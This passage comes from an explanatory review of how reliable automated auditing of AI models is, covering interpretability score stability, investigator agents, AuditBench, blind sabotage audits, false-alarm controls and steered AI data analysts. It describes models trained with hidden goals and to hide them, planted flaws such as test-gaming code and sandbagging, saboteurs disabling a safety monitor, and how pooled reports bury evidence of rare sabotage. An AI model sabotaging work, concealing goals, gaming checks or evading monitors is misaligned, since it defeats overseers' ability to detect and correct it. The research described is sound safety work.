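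- Simulation: the scorer predicts from the description how strongly the feature responds to each token, and the score is the correlation with the real responses.
- Detection: the scorer picks out the passages to which the feature responds.
- Fuzzing: the scorer judges whether somebody has marked the right words within a passage.
- Purity: the score measures whether the feature's strongest responses are all to the concept described.

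The team aimed for about 250 features in each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They tried four collections of text, two models to write the descriptions and three rewordings of each description. For the test closest to a simple rerun, they drew ten passages at random, five times, from the 100 that activated a feature most strongly.

They summarised the results with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

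ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within).

It is 1 if every feature gets the same score in every repetition, and 0 if two scores of the same feature differ as much as scores of two different features. The team counts values below 0.5 as poor and values of 0.75 or more as good. Each cell below lists the value for Pythia first, then the value for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
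|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of passages | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Collection of text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Model writing the description | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

A true share of variation can't be negative, so the small negative estimates amount to zero. Low values for a change of text don't always indicate a problem, because a feature may respond to one kind of text and not another. That explanation doesn't apply to a random draw from the same pool, and every value in that row is poor.

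On Pythia, the random draw accounted for between half and two thirds of the variance in simulation and purity scores (the paper's text and table give somewhat different figures). Researchers often use these scores to compare sparse autoencoder designs, but the design accounted for a few per cent of the variance at most. The team describes these shares as approximate because they did not test every combination of choices.

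Rankings were no steadier. For every scoring method except fuzzing, the ten highest-scoring features from one draw of passages overlapped with the ten from another draw about as much as two random selections would, or less. Two random selections of ten from about 240 features would share less than one feature on average. After a rewording, by contrast, about nine of the top ten features stayed the same for both simulation and detection on Apertus. A researcher who studies only the ten best-explained features would therefore have studied almost entirely different ones if the software had drawn other passages.

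Comparing the text of several reports can miss variation in their scores. Five draws for one Pythia feature led to nearly identical descriptions, each with a detection score of 0.65, but their simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the noise came from the passages used for scoring, since the descriptions barely changed.

Over all the Pythia features in the test, the mean simulation scores for the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. If the software draws passages for each feature independently, an average over more than 200 features should barely change between draws, so something probably changed for all the features at once. Such a shift would lower the intraclass correlation even if the features kept their order, but it would not change the top ten, so the evidence from the rankings still holds. Someone who tried five draws and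 published only the best would report a score of 0.52 instead of the mean of the five, 0.19.

### A check and a checklist

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a Stability Check to run before interpreting any scores. The researcher repeats the evaluation several times, varying only one factor, and calculates the intraclass correlation, which should be at least 0.5, and the overlap between the top-ranked features, which should be at least twice what chance would produce. They recommend starting with the random draw because it is easy to vary and often the largest source of instability. Their five-draw test on Pythia took about 6,000 calls to a language model and six hours. Passing the check is a minimum condition for comparing scores, and they say explicitly that it doesn't establish validity.

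A regulator could not apply the intraclass correlation directly to one shopping assistant, because it compares variation within targets to variation between targets and so requires more than one target. The regulator would first have to run the agent several times on each of a range of other models. Those runs would show how consistent the agent is in general, and the runs on the shopping assistant would show whether this case is unusual.

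Their Minimum Reporting Checklist has five entries:

| Entry | What the researcher reports |
|---|---|
| Corpus | Name, size and type of the text |
| Sampling | How many passages the describing model saw, and how the researcher chose them |
| Draws | The number of independent draws, with a single draw acknowledged as a limitation |
| Explainer | Name and version of the model that wrote the descriptions |
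| Stability | At least one measure, either the intraclass correlation or the overlap of top-ranked features |

Most of this applies to investigator agents if "draws" is replaced with "runs". However, the checklist protects against carelessness more than against selective reporting. A lab that made five draws and kept the best could write "one draw", acknowledge the limitation and satisfy that entry, and a reader could not tell.

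### Agreement without validity

Runs can agree because the agent already knows a published answer. Claude Opus 4.1 knew the answer for one of the circuits that Haklay and colleagues gave their agent. That circuit helps a model complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

The agent's reports gave no sign of this. The agent did not say it recognised the task, and it mostly used different terms from the original paper. It also got some components wrong, even though it had memorised the answers. On another task, where it didn't claim to know the published findings, it could still guess an algorithm close to the one researchers had reported. Only a few such circuits appear in the literature, so an informed guess is fairly likely to be right. GPT-5, which judged the agent's answers, could also recall the published account of the sentence-completion circuit.

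To test whether the agent relied on evidence or memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with shuffled versions of the same results. Its accuracy fell substantially once shuffled data made up more than 70% of the mix, which wouldn't have happened if it had relied only on memory. Below that level its accuracy barely changed, either because the agent fell back on memory or because it could still detect the pattern despite the shuffled data. So the agent did use its experiments, but we can't tell from its successes how much it relied on them. A regulator could run an equivalent test by giving the agent shuffled data about the shopping assistant. If the agent still reported a preference for Brennick, its report would not be evidence about the model.

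Runs can also agree because the agent makes the same arbitrary choice each time. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), agents carried out attacks meant to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Claude succeeded in all 18 runs, and its scores were identical across repetitions because it chose the same random seed, 42, each time. GPT-4.1 sometimes chose another seed, and one of its measurements then shifted slightly. Three runs with the same seed do not measure how much the result depends on the seed.

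Measuring validity requires targets with known answers that the agent can't recall from memory. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used 84 small transformers that carry out known programs, such as counting or sorting, and left out the sentence-completion circuit because agents might remember it. Agents built on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro put 74% to 79% of the components into the right one of five categories. Their written explanations did worse, scoring 0.46 to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agents' early hypotheses usually fitted what they had observed, and most failures came later, when they tested a hypothesis incompletely or their code didn't run. GPT-5.4's code ran without an error only 52% of the time, compared with 93% for Claude's. A hypothesis that fits the first observations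 may recur in run after run, so agreement between runs would not replace a sound test of it.

### Choosing among runs that differ

Haklay and colleagues also measured the effect of picking the best run. For each circuit, their agent analysed the components three times, and Claude sorted the components by function five times per analysis, giving fifteen groupings. To score a grouping without relying on the published answer, the team swapped the weights of two attention heads and measured how much the model's output changed, since heads with the same function should be interchangeable. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when heads are more interchangeable within groups than between them.

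| Circuit | Random grouping | Agent, mean | Agent, best | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence completion, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Sentence completion, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.17 |

On average, the agent did worse than the experts on all five circuits, but its best grouping did better than the experts on three. A company selling the agent could truthfully advertise the second result.

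Haklay and colleagues suggest using the score to choose among runs when nobody knows the right answer. This is defensible because the rule is explicit and doesn't depend on which conclusion the user prefers. How well it works depends on how closely the score tracks the quality of a grouping. On four of the circuits, higher-scoring groupings tended to be closer to the experts' groupings, with rank correlations from 0.32 to 0.74. On the Pythia circuit, the correlation was 0.03, so picking the highest-scoring run would have brought the user no closer to the experts' grouping.

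### Steady averages, unsteady cases

The largest set of repeated agent runs comes from programming, where tests can show whether the agent succeeded. Bjarnason and colleagues ran agents ten times on each of 500 software problems, using three models, two sets of agent software and two temperature settings, for 60,000 attempts. The share of problems solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten runs, depending on the configuration. Setting the temperature to zero, which removes random sampling, did not reduce this spread, and it lowered one agent's average from 31.4% to 20.4%.

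The spread of a few points is in an average over 500 problems, and results on individual problems vary more. The agent that solved 52.9% of the problems at least once in five attempts solved only 15.5% in all five. It solved the other 37% in some attempts but not all. For a stronger agent, this share was 27%. Averages are still reliable for comparing two agents, given enough runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that about nine runs per agent will usually reveal a two-point difference, and about 36 a one-point difference. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) has since followed their advice in comparing coding agents. A regulator investigating one shopping assistant can't rely on such an average, because the investigation is comparable to a single problem.

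The runs usually diverged within the first 1% of their text. In one example at temperature zero, two attempts to fix the same bug in Django, a widely used web framework, were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first went straight to one file and inserted its change in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the problem.

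Newer agents are not always more consistent. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 tasks that involve operating a computer. It fully completed 42 tasks in every run, six in none, and two in only some. *Unsatz* (2026) repeated scientific-discovery problems three times and found intraclass correlations of 0.69 for Gemini, 0.66 for DeepSeek, 0.55 for Claude and 0.45 for GPT. Its reported variance implies that two attempts by Claude or GPT at the same problem would disagree about a quarter of the time. Part of the gap between models reflects difficulty, because Claude and GPT solved about half of their problems, and runs can disagree most often when the success rate is near one half.

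An interpretability investigation is more like a discovery problem than like filling in an on-screen form, but neither result gives a figure for its run-to-run variability. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against borrowing a variance estimate from another model or set of tasks, because the variance depends on the model, the tasks and the test set-up together.

### Routine improvements and insights

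Some kinds of result repeat better than others. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents published scientific machine-learning models and asked them to improve each one within twelve hours. They reran Claude Opus 4.6 on six of their 20 benchmarks, for a total of four runs on each.

| Benchmark | Improvement in each of four runs (%) |
|---|---|
| ATAT (astronomy) | 0.8, 0.5, 0.9, −0.3 |
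| DART-Eval (genomics) | 6.1, 5.8, 6.4, 6.2 |
| TIDMAD (dark-matter signals) | 7.4, 7.7, 7.1, 7.8 |
| CheMixHub (chemical mixtures) | 11.9, 12.4, 10.7, 11.3 |
| Mars-Bench (images of Mars) | 46.4, 45.1, 47.6, 44.3 |
| PFDelta (electricity grids) | 64.4, 65.3, 32.5, 29.4 |

The size of the gain doesn't explain the difference. On Mars-Bench, the agent greatly improved the results in every run by replacing part of the system with a stronger existing model. On PFDelta, the largest gains depended on a less obvious idea that the agent had in two of the four runs, building a version of the final test measure into the training objective. PFDelta is only one benchmark, so this result supports the distinction between engineering and insight but doesn't establish it.

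A single run of this kind can change which agent ranks first. Opus had the highest average improvement across the 20 benchmarks, at 10.4%, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 second at 9.6%. If the published PFDelta run had been the one with a 29.4% gain, Opus's average would have been about 8.7%, and Sonnet would have come first. For this reason, Zhong and colleagues do not treat the averages as a ranking. Reruns also affected the comparison, because Gemini 3.1 Pro often finished without saving a usable model and the team repeated those runs until it saved one. On TIDMAD this took five runs, and Gemini's result was then the best of any agent. The team disclosed the reruns and said that they probably inflate Gemini's score.

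Zhong and colleagues argue that it matters most whether the best run brings a new insight. That makes sense for their benchmarks. A separate agent tests every improved model on data that the first agent never saw, so an idea that passes is good even if the first agent found it by luck.

The PFDelta result also affects how much a failure to reproduce a finding should count against it. Suppose the regulator's agent discovered the preference for Brennick only because it posed as a customer who already owned a rival's coffee machine. If the agent tries this in half of its runs, three runs by the developer would all miss the preference one time in eight, even though it is real.

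## Tests with planted behaviours and with models that have none

Researchers can't measure the agent's detection rate or false-alarm rate on the shopping assistant, because whether it favours Brennick is in dispute. They instead measure these rates on models with a planted behaviour and on control models without one. So far, they have measured detection much more often than false alarms.

### The auditing game

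In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and another group investigates the model without knowing what the flaw is. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which the flaw was a hidden goal. The model's training data included invented documents about supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. In the reading-group notes *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Boyer (2025) counts 53 of these biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The model learned to give answers that fit these biases, and the researchers also trained it to conceal this. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four human teams found the hidden goal.

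A person can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. People also differ in skill, and there are too few experts for meaningful statistics. Researchers can measure an agent's success rate by running it repeatedly from the same starting state, with no memory of earlier runs.

### From 13% to 42%

In this game, Anthropic's investigator agent succeeded in 13% of single runs, and in 42% of attempts when an outer agent pooled parallel runs. VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* gives a range of 10–13% for single runs. The agent could talk to the target, search its training data and use interpretability tools. Both the search and the interpretability tools were important for winning.

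Boyer's notes and TAO Daily's *Anthropic deploys AI agents to audit models for safety* both give the number of pooled reports as ten. If that is right, pooling worked much less well than it could have. Four independent runs would already have a 43% chance of at least one success, and ten would have a 75% chance.

Differences in difficulty between targets can't explain this gap, because there was only one target. Its runs began from identical states and differed only by chance, so the formula for independent runs should hold. About three in four sets of ten reports should have contained a correct one, yet the outer agent succeeded only 42% of the time. Even if all its successes came from those sets, it failed on 44% of them. That figure falls to 35% if the single-run success rate is 10% instead of 13%. These estimates are rough because both success rates and the number ten are uncertain.

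On average, only 1.3 of ten reports are correct, so an outer agent that favours the findings most reports mention will usually discard the correct one. It can also investigate further, but it has to choose which lead to pursue.

Anthropic warns that it used the same game to develop and test the agent. It took steps against overfitting, but it probably kept prompts and tools partly because they helped on this target. The 13% success rate may therefore be too high for an unfamiliar model. The example transcripts show only successes, as their caption states. They illustrate how a successful run unfolds, but nearly seven runs failed for each one that succeeded.

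In another test, the researchers used instructions to give each target model one of ten flaws and, by Boyer's account, ran the agent fifty times on each. The agent still failed to identify two of the flaws, a habit of writing code that only passes the tests and a habit of quietly underperforming on research.

### AuditBench and the choice of tools

A test with one hidden goal can't show how much detection varies between behaviours. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 target models, four for each of 14 behaviours. Two learned the behaviour from sample conversations and two from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess, using a stronger method for one model in each pair. They ran their agent 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

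Every investigator agent could chat with the target, and most had one other tool. Prefilling lets the investigator write the first words of the target's reply. In user sampling, the target writes the user's next message instead of its own, and in text completion it continues raw text. The "scaffolded" versions of these tools use a helper model to write up to 100 varied prompts at once. Petri is a separate automated agent that turns short instructions into long test conversations, and the investigator could read summaries of the 50 most suspicious ones.

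| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that read the target's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession. But they lowered it by between three and four points on models given the stronger training.

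The averages hide larger differences between behaviours. In the table below, counts out of 64 cover all four models with the behaviour, and counts out of 16 cover a single model.

| Planted behaviour | Ordinary chat | With another tool |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds information from users who might harm animals | 60 of 64 | 37 of 64 with Petri |
| Defers to users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 with Petri |
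| Sceptical of laws to regulate AI | 1 of 16 | 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, 15 of 16 with scaffolded prefilling |
| Gives only praise to Anthropic researchers | Rarely found | 15 of 16 and 14 of 16 on two models with scaffolded user sampling |

An agent's detection rate therefore depends on the tool it uses. On the model that is sceptical of AI regulation, a developer who used ordinary chat would have a 52% chance of getting ten clean reports from ten runs. A regulator who used scaffolded prefilling would almost certainly detect the behaviour on the first run. Neither would need to hide a run to get these results. With the sparse autoencoder, two runs on this model would disagree about half the time.

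The counts also show why using two different tools can be better than using one tool twice. If the four models for each behaviour were equally hard, two runs with ordinary chat would find the deference to users 46% of the time. One run with chat and one with Petri would find it 74% of the time, and would still find the concern for animals 97% of the time.

Sixteen runs are enough to tell a low success rate from a high one (1 success versus 15), but too few to estimate the rate precisely. Eight successes, for example, are compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from 25% to 75%. The 64 runs per behaviour are also less informative than their number suggests, because they cover only four models.

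*AuditBench* has a milder form of the problem Anthropic had with its game. The researchers chose their tools' settings using 12 of the 56 models. As an example of a tool making a difference, they picked one of those 12, on which the sparse autoencoder raised detection from 1 of 16 to 8 of 16. On average, sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model.

The results in *AuditBench* also depend on the agent it used, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. Sheshadri and colleagues expect better agents to need less help from scaffolding, so the ranking of tools may change and would have to be measured again with a current agent.

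### Ten guesses and a guaranteed culprit

An *AuditBench* run ends with up to ten predictions and succeeds if another language model judges that at least one captures the planted behaviour, regardless of the others. With ordinary chat, 35.5% of 896 runs succeeded, or about 318. If every run made ten predictions and each successful run had exactly one match, only about one prediction in 28 would be right about the planted behaviour.

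That rule is reasonable for comparing tools, because every tool gets ten guesses, but a court needs to know how likely a particular accusation is to be true. If the Brennick run had ended with ten accusations, and "favours Brennick" was the seventh, *AuditBench* would have counted it as a full success, but the regulator would still have had to decide which of the ten to pursue.

Predictions that match no planted flaw are not all false, because the researchers did not remove the flaws that the original model already had, and an agent may list one of those. Counting the unmatched predictions on this benchmark is therefore not enough to calculate a false-alarm rate.

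The agent's system prompt also states that the researchers have deliberately inserted a misaligned behaviour. A message urging the agent to continue repeats this and tells it to keep looking even if it is certain it has found the behaviour. The final prompt calls for the candidates most likely to be the inserted behaviour. The helper models that write prompts for the scaffolded tools receive the same information, and so does a simpler version of the investigator that reads tool outputs without questioning the target. The prompts used to filter sparse autoencoder features for relevance don't mention a planted behaviour.

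An agent with these instructions never has to decide whether the model has any planted behaviour at all. It may submit fewer than ten candidates, but it is told to aim for close to ten and to keep less certain ones if some evidence supports them. It would probably still submit a list for a model with no planted behaviour, so its false-alarm rate, meaning how often it reports at least one behaviour for such a model, could be close to 100%. The fact that it reported something would then be worthless as evidence that a behaviour had been planted.

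The instructions guard somewhat against careless accusations by requiring the agent, for each candidate behaviour, to quote the target's replies, describe similar prompts that did not trigger the behaviour, and state its remaining doubts. Comparing prompts helps to establish what triggers a behaviour, but because all the replies come from the same model, it can't show whether an ordinary model would behave in the same way.

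*AuditBench* reports no runs of the agent on an unmodified model, but its existing data could give a first estimate of false alarms for specific claims. For flattery, researchers could take the lists from the 52 models without planted flattery, 832 for each set of tools, and count how many include it. This would identify an agent that reports flattery in every model, even though that agent would do well on the models with planted flattery. The estimate would not replace runs on unmodified models with neutral instructions, because the agents were set up to find a planted behaviour and some of the 52 models may flatter users anyway.

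### How pooling buried the evidence

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a light version of Anthropic's pre-release audit on five models, all based on a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal work. Three were saboteurs, trained to do things like delete data or break code when working for Anthropic, but not trained to hide it. The two benign models were the starting model itself and a copy with extra training on documents derived from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave.

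Anthropic's internal version of Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions, scored each transcript for several kinds of bad behaviour, and wrote a summary report on each model. Bowman, who does the equivalent job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs. He identified all five correctly, rating each saboteur more than 97% likely to be one and each benign model less than 50% likely.

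On its own, the automated agent identified only one of the three saboteurs, the one that researchers had trained on the most blatant sabotage. The other two models' summary reports and average scores did not stand out from those of the benign models. The agent almost always flagged the sabotage correctly in its summaries and scores for individual transcripts, but it lost this evidence when it combined thousands of transcripts into one report.

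Averaging scores across many transcripts hides rare behaviour. Suppose that ordinary transcripts score 2 out of 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and that ten of a model's 2,100 transcripts contain sabotage and score 10. Those ten raise the model's average by 0.04. Chance alone moves an average of 2,100 scores by about the same amount, so nobody could detect the sabotage from the average. Someone who sorted the transcripts by score would find it almost immediately.

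The written summary had a similar problem. All five models showed a lot of erratic misbehaviour, which left less room for the incriminating transcripts. Treutlein and colleagues say that the automated agent would have succeeded by itself if the benign models had been as well behaved as the released Sonnet 4.5. But the benign models also scored clearly worse than the released model, so an auditor who used the released model as the baseline for benign behaviour could easily have accused them.

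Anthropic's 2025 outer agent combined ten reports and this audit combined about two thousand transcripts, but both dropped correct findings that single runs had made. A regulator who receives only a pooled report can't tell whether the search found nothing or found something that was later dropped.

### Reading only the worst transcripts

Bowman caught the other two saboteurs by reading some of the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour. The score for bizarre, unprompted behaviour was especially useful. Reading only high-scoring transcripts is a sensible way to look for something rare when there are 2,100 transcripts and two hours to review them.

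Presenting only the worst transcripts from an audit is also a form of selection, because every model has a worst transcript. If a model without the suspected behaviour produces an incriminating-looking transcript by chance once in a thousand conversations, an audit of 2,100 conversations has an 88% chance of containing at least one. A regulator who shows a court the five worst conversations with a shopping assistant may therefore have shown only that the search was long.

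The blind test dealt with this by treating the benign models the same way. Bowman could compare the worst transcripts from the saboteurs with the worst from the benign models, without knowing which was which. One benign model had produced a false and misleading report while acting as a monitor, which would look bad in isolation. He searched for further clear cases from that model and could not substantiate any, but he found several from each saboteur.

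How strongly a selected transcript counts as evidence depends on how often a control model produces anything like it. In separate tests, the researchers' automated judge found small flaws that might be sabotage in the work of all five models, but found unmistakable sabotage only in the saboteurs' work. One audit transcript shows a saboteur "repairing" a safety monitor by making its detection functions return nothing. If benign models never do that, one example is strong evidence, however many transcripts the auditor searched. An ordinary-looking bug would be evidence only if the target model produced such bugs more often than a control.

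The agent's methods can also draw incriminating text from innocent models. Some of the saboteurs' admissions came from prefilling, which makes the target continue a sentence such as "my real goal is to". An innocent model may also continue it with something alarming. Treutlein and colleagues think the audit would probably have succeeded without these admissions, because it also found sabotage in the models' actions. Steering can also mislead. In *AuditBench*, models steered towards honesty often confessed to misbehaviour they did not have, and the investigator then wasted effort on false leads.

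A court could accept evidence from the worst transcripts if the party had chosen the score and the number of transcripts in advance, and had also submitted the worst transcripts from suitable control models. Bowman came to prefer the bizarre-behaviour score through the audit, so anyone relying on that score in a later audit would need to choose it before starting.

His perfect result also comes from only five models. Someone guessing at random would classify all five correctly one time in 32, or one time in ten if they knew there were three saboteurs. An auditor who wrongly accused half of all benign models would still clear the two benign models in this test a quarter of the time.

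### What controls have shown about false alarms

The best measurements of false alarms come from a related problem, detecting customers who misuse fine-tuning. Companies let customers fine-tune their models (train them further on the customer's own data), and some customers use this to remove safeguards. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, built an agent that inspects the customer's data, questions the model before and after training, and gives a risk score from 0 to 10. The agent doesn't use interpretability tools. Egler et al. point out that false alarms matter here in a way they didn't in the original auditing game, where the auditor already knew the model was misaligned.

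The agent audited eight harmful fine-tuned models and five benign ones, each 20 times with every set of tools. The user must choose the score at which the agent raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more harmful models but also flags more benign ones. The table gives detection rates at three false-alarm rates.

| Tools | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
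| Questioning the models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Reading the training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Both | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Both, plus a safety test adapted to the suspected attack | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

With all tools, allowing 1% false alarms instead of none raises detection from 6.2% to 56.2%. There were 100 audits of benign models for each set of tools, so 1% is a single audit, and the whole difference comes from one benign model that once received a very high score. The best set of tools also differs between columns of the table. Anyone who chose the tools and the threshold after seeing the table would overstate how well the agent works on new models.

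An alarm at the 1% threshold has an estimated likelihood ratio of 56, but that estimate relies on a single false alarm in 100 audits. The true false-alarm rate could plausibly be about 5%, which would lower the ratio to about ten. The uncertainty is wider than this range, because the 100 audits cover only five models and the agent may often flag other kinds of benign model.

Egler and colleagues also tried pooling in the style of Anthropic's outer agent, giving another agent ten audits of the same model. This agent could read the full transcripts and investigate further before giving its own score. The detection rate without false alarms rose from 5.6% for a single audit to 49.4%. Counting an alarm in any of ten independent audits would have given a rate of about 44%, so pooling did slightly better than this simple calculation predicts, whereas Anthropic's pooling did much worse. One likely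 reason is that risk scores preserve partial evidence. An audit that scores just below the threshold counts as a miss by itself, but several such audits together can lead the pooling agent to give a higher score. Access to the full transcripts may also have helped, since evidence in the Anthropic audit's transcripts did not reach the summary.

An agent in Anthropic's 2025 work builds a test for a behaviour that researchers specify, and 88% of its runs distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. This figure is less informative because it combines misses with false alarms, and because researchers told the agent what to look for. Benign models were also wrongly suspected in an auditing game that the UK AI Security Institute ran in 2025.

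Sheshadri and colleagues found indirect evidence of false alarms when they scanned 11,060 of their agent's transcripts for misbehaviour that they had not planted. The scan did find one real problem, in 20.3% of the transcripts, where some target models continued past the end of their own replies and invented the user's next message. The team traced this to a mistake in the training data, corrected it, retrained the affected models and reran the experiments. When they tried to reproduce the other flagged behaviours, using about 17,000 new replies, each appeared less than 1% of the time.

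### Which controls, and how many

A control can also test an interpretability method by itself. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a well-known demonstration in which a brain scan of a dead salmon appeared to show activity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes testing an explanation of a neural network against explanations of networks that have learned nothing. The researcher replaces the trained weights with random ones, applies the same method, and scores the resulting explanation by the same measure of fit. After doing this for B random networks, the researcher calculates

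p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (1 + B).

Suppose a feature said to represent favouritism towards Brennick scores 0.8, and two of 99 random networks produce a "favouritism feature" that scores at least as well. Then p is (2 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.03. Adding 1 to both counts keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen significance level.

Comparison with a random network rules out explanations that the method would produce from random computation, but it can't show that an explanation is correct. It is also useless as a control for an agent that talks to its target, because a random network writes gibberish. Doing better than a random network wouldn't show that the shopping assistant favours Brennick, since any trained model that knows about kitchen appliances might have a feature that responds to the name. Testing that claim requires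 a competent model that knows about Brennick and treats it like any other brand.

The same formula gives the number of control models an investigation needs. If the target looks worse than every one of B comparable controls, the smallest possible p is 1/(1 + B). For any single target, that minimum is 1/3 with two controls, as in the January 2026 test, and 1/6 with five, as in Egler and colleagues' test. Reaching the usual 5% threshold requires 19 controls. More runs on the same two controls would measure those two more precisely, but would provide little information about how models without planted behaviours vary.

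The controls also have to resemble the target in everything except the behaviour. Fine-tuning has side effects, and an agent that compares a fine-tuned model with an untouched one may only be detecting the fine-tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some of their models invented facts about themselves or drifted off topic in ways unrelated to the planted behaviour. In the January 2026 test, the model with extra training on Claude's constitution was a better kind of control because it had been through similar training with harmless content.

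For the Brennick case, the regulator could take an open model and fine-tune 19 or more versions on ordinary shop conversations, with a different mix of products in each and no preference for any brand. It would then run the agent on every version, using the same prompts, tools and number of runs as for the retailer's assistant. The instructions would have to leave open whether there was anything to find. If the agent reported favouritism towards some brand in six of the clean versions, the court could give less weight to the same report about Brennick.

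## Experiments on selective reporting by AI analysts

These experiments concern data analysis, not interpretability. Researchers gave AI agents a dataset, such as survey answers or share returns, and a question about it. The agents chose their own methods and wrote reports. The experiments are the closest evidence available on how far someone can steer an agent's conclusions without obviously departing from good method. The results may not hold for agents that investigate language models.

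### Telling the analyst what to look for

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran AI analysts 4,946 times on three datasets to measure how much instructions matter. One dataset concerns whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, and 20 of 29 human teams had found significant bias in it. Another comes from a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and the third from American election surveys that cover people's politics and how much television news they watch. Bertran and colleagues fixed the quantity to estimate, so that analysts couldn't disagree just by measuring different things, but let the analysts choose which records to drop, which variables to adjust for and which statistical model to fit.

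The analysts used four language models and worked under five sets of instructions. A separate auditor agent read the complete transcript of each run and rejected runs with serious faults, such as invented results or the wrong quantity.

| Instructions to the analyst | Runs rejected by the auditor |
|---|---|
| Sceptical: the hypothesis is probably false | 21% |
| Neutral | 23% |
| Enthusiastic: the hypothesis is true | 22% |
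| Search for the strongest defensible support | 53% |
| The same, plus an order to maximise the support by any means | 57% |

The auditor accepted 3,303 runs, or 67%. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher under the most insistent instructions than under the sceptical ones, by 34 percentage points on the election data and 66 on the programming trial. Most of the shift came from telling the agent to search for support. Stating a belief without asking for support had a modest effect.

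The auditor could see the whole search, which probably helps explain why it rejected so many of the runs told to look for support. The gap between runs with different instructions was narrower among accepted runs than among all runs, but it remained. Rejecting 57% of the runs told to look for support is only a small obstacle, because a user who keeps trying will get one accepted after 2.3 attempts on average.

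A written method made a larger difference in one test. Bertran and colleagues gave the AI analysts the documented method of one human team from the referee study and let them depart from it where they saw reason to. The AI analysts' estimates clustered around the team's own, so at least for that question, their remaining choices had little effect on the answer.

### Opposing beliefs and a hundred analyses

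Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, never asked their agents for a particular result. They chose four questions on which human researchers disagree: whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, whether coffee is good for health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question, they ran 20 agents with one belief and 20 with the opposite belief. A run had these steps:

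1. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 working in the Claude Code software, received the data, the question and a short paragraph stating its belief. Every agent also received the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously.
2. It fitted ten statistical models and looked at the results.
3. It explained what it would change and fitted ten more, until it had done ten rounds. It saved the code, result and reasons for all 100 analyses.
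4. It chose one of the 100 as its finding.
5. Another agent checked the chosen analysis and repaired the calculation of uncertainty where necessary. An agent from a different company then passed or failed it.

On the immigration question, agents with pro-immigration beliefs tended to report that immigration raises support for welfare, while agents with anti-immigration beliefs tended to report that it lowers support. The two groups' average estimates differed by 0.020, or two percentage points of support for each extra percentage point of immigrants in the population. Among human teams who had analysed the same survey, the estimates of pro- and anti-immigration teams differed by 0.028. The agents' results differed about nine times as much as the humans' in statistical significance.

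Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, removing any real connection to people's attitudes. The two groups of agents still differed by 0.008, 40% of the gap on the real data, and found effects in opposite directions.

Because the agents logged everything, Miao and colleagues could separate the gap into exploration, which is how much it grew from the average first-round analysis to the average tenth-round analysis, and selection, which is how much more it grew from the tenth-round average to the analysis the agent chose to report. In the first round, the gap was close to zero on all four questions. It widened steadily over the next nine rounds and widened again when the agents chose what to report. Both stages contributed substantially on every question.

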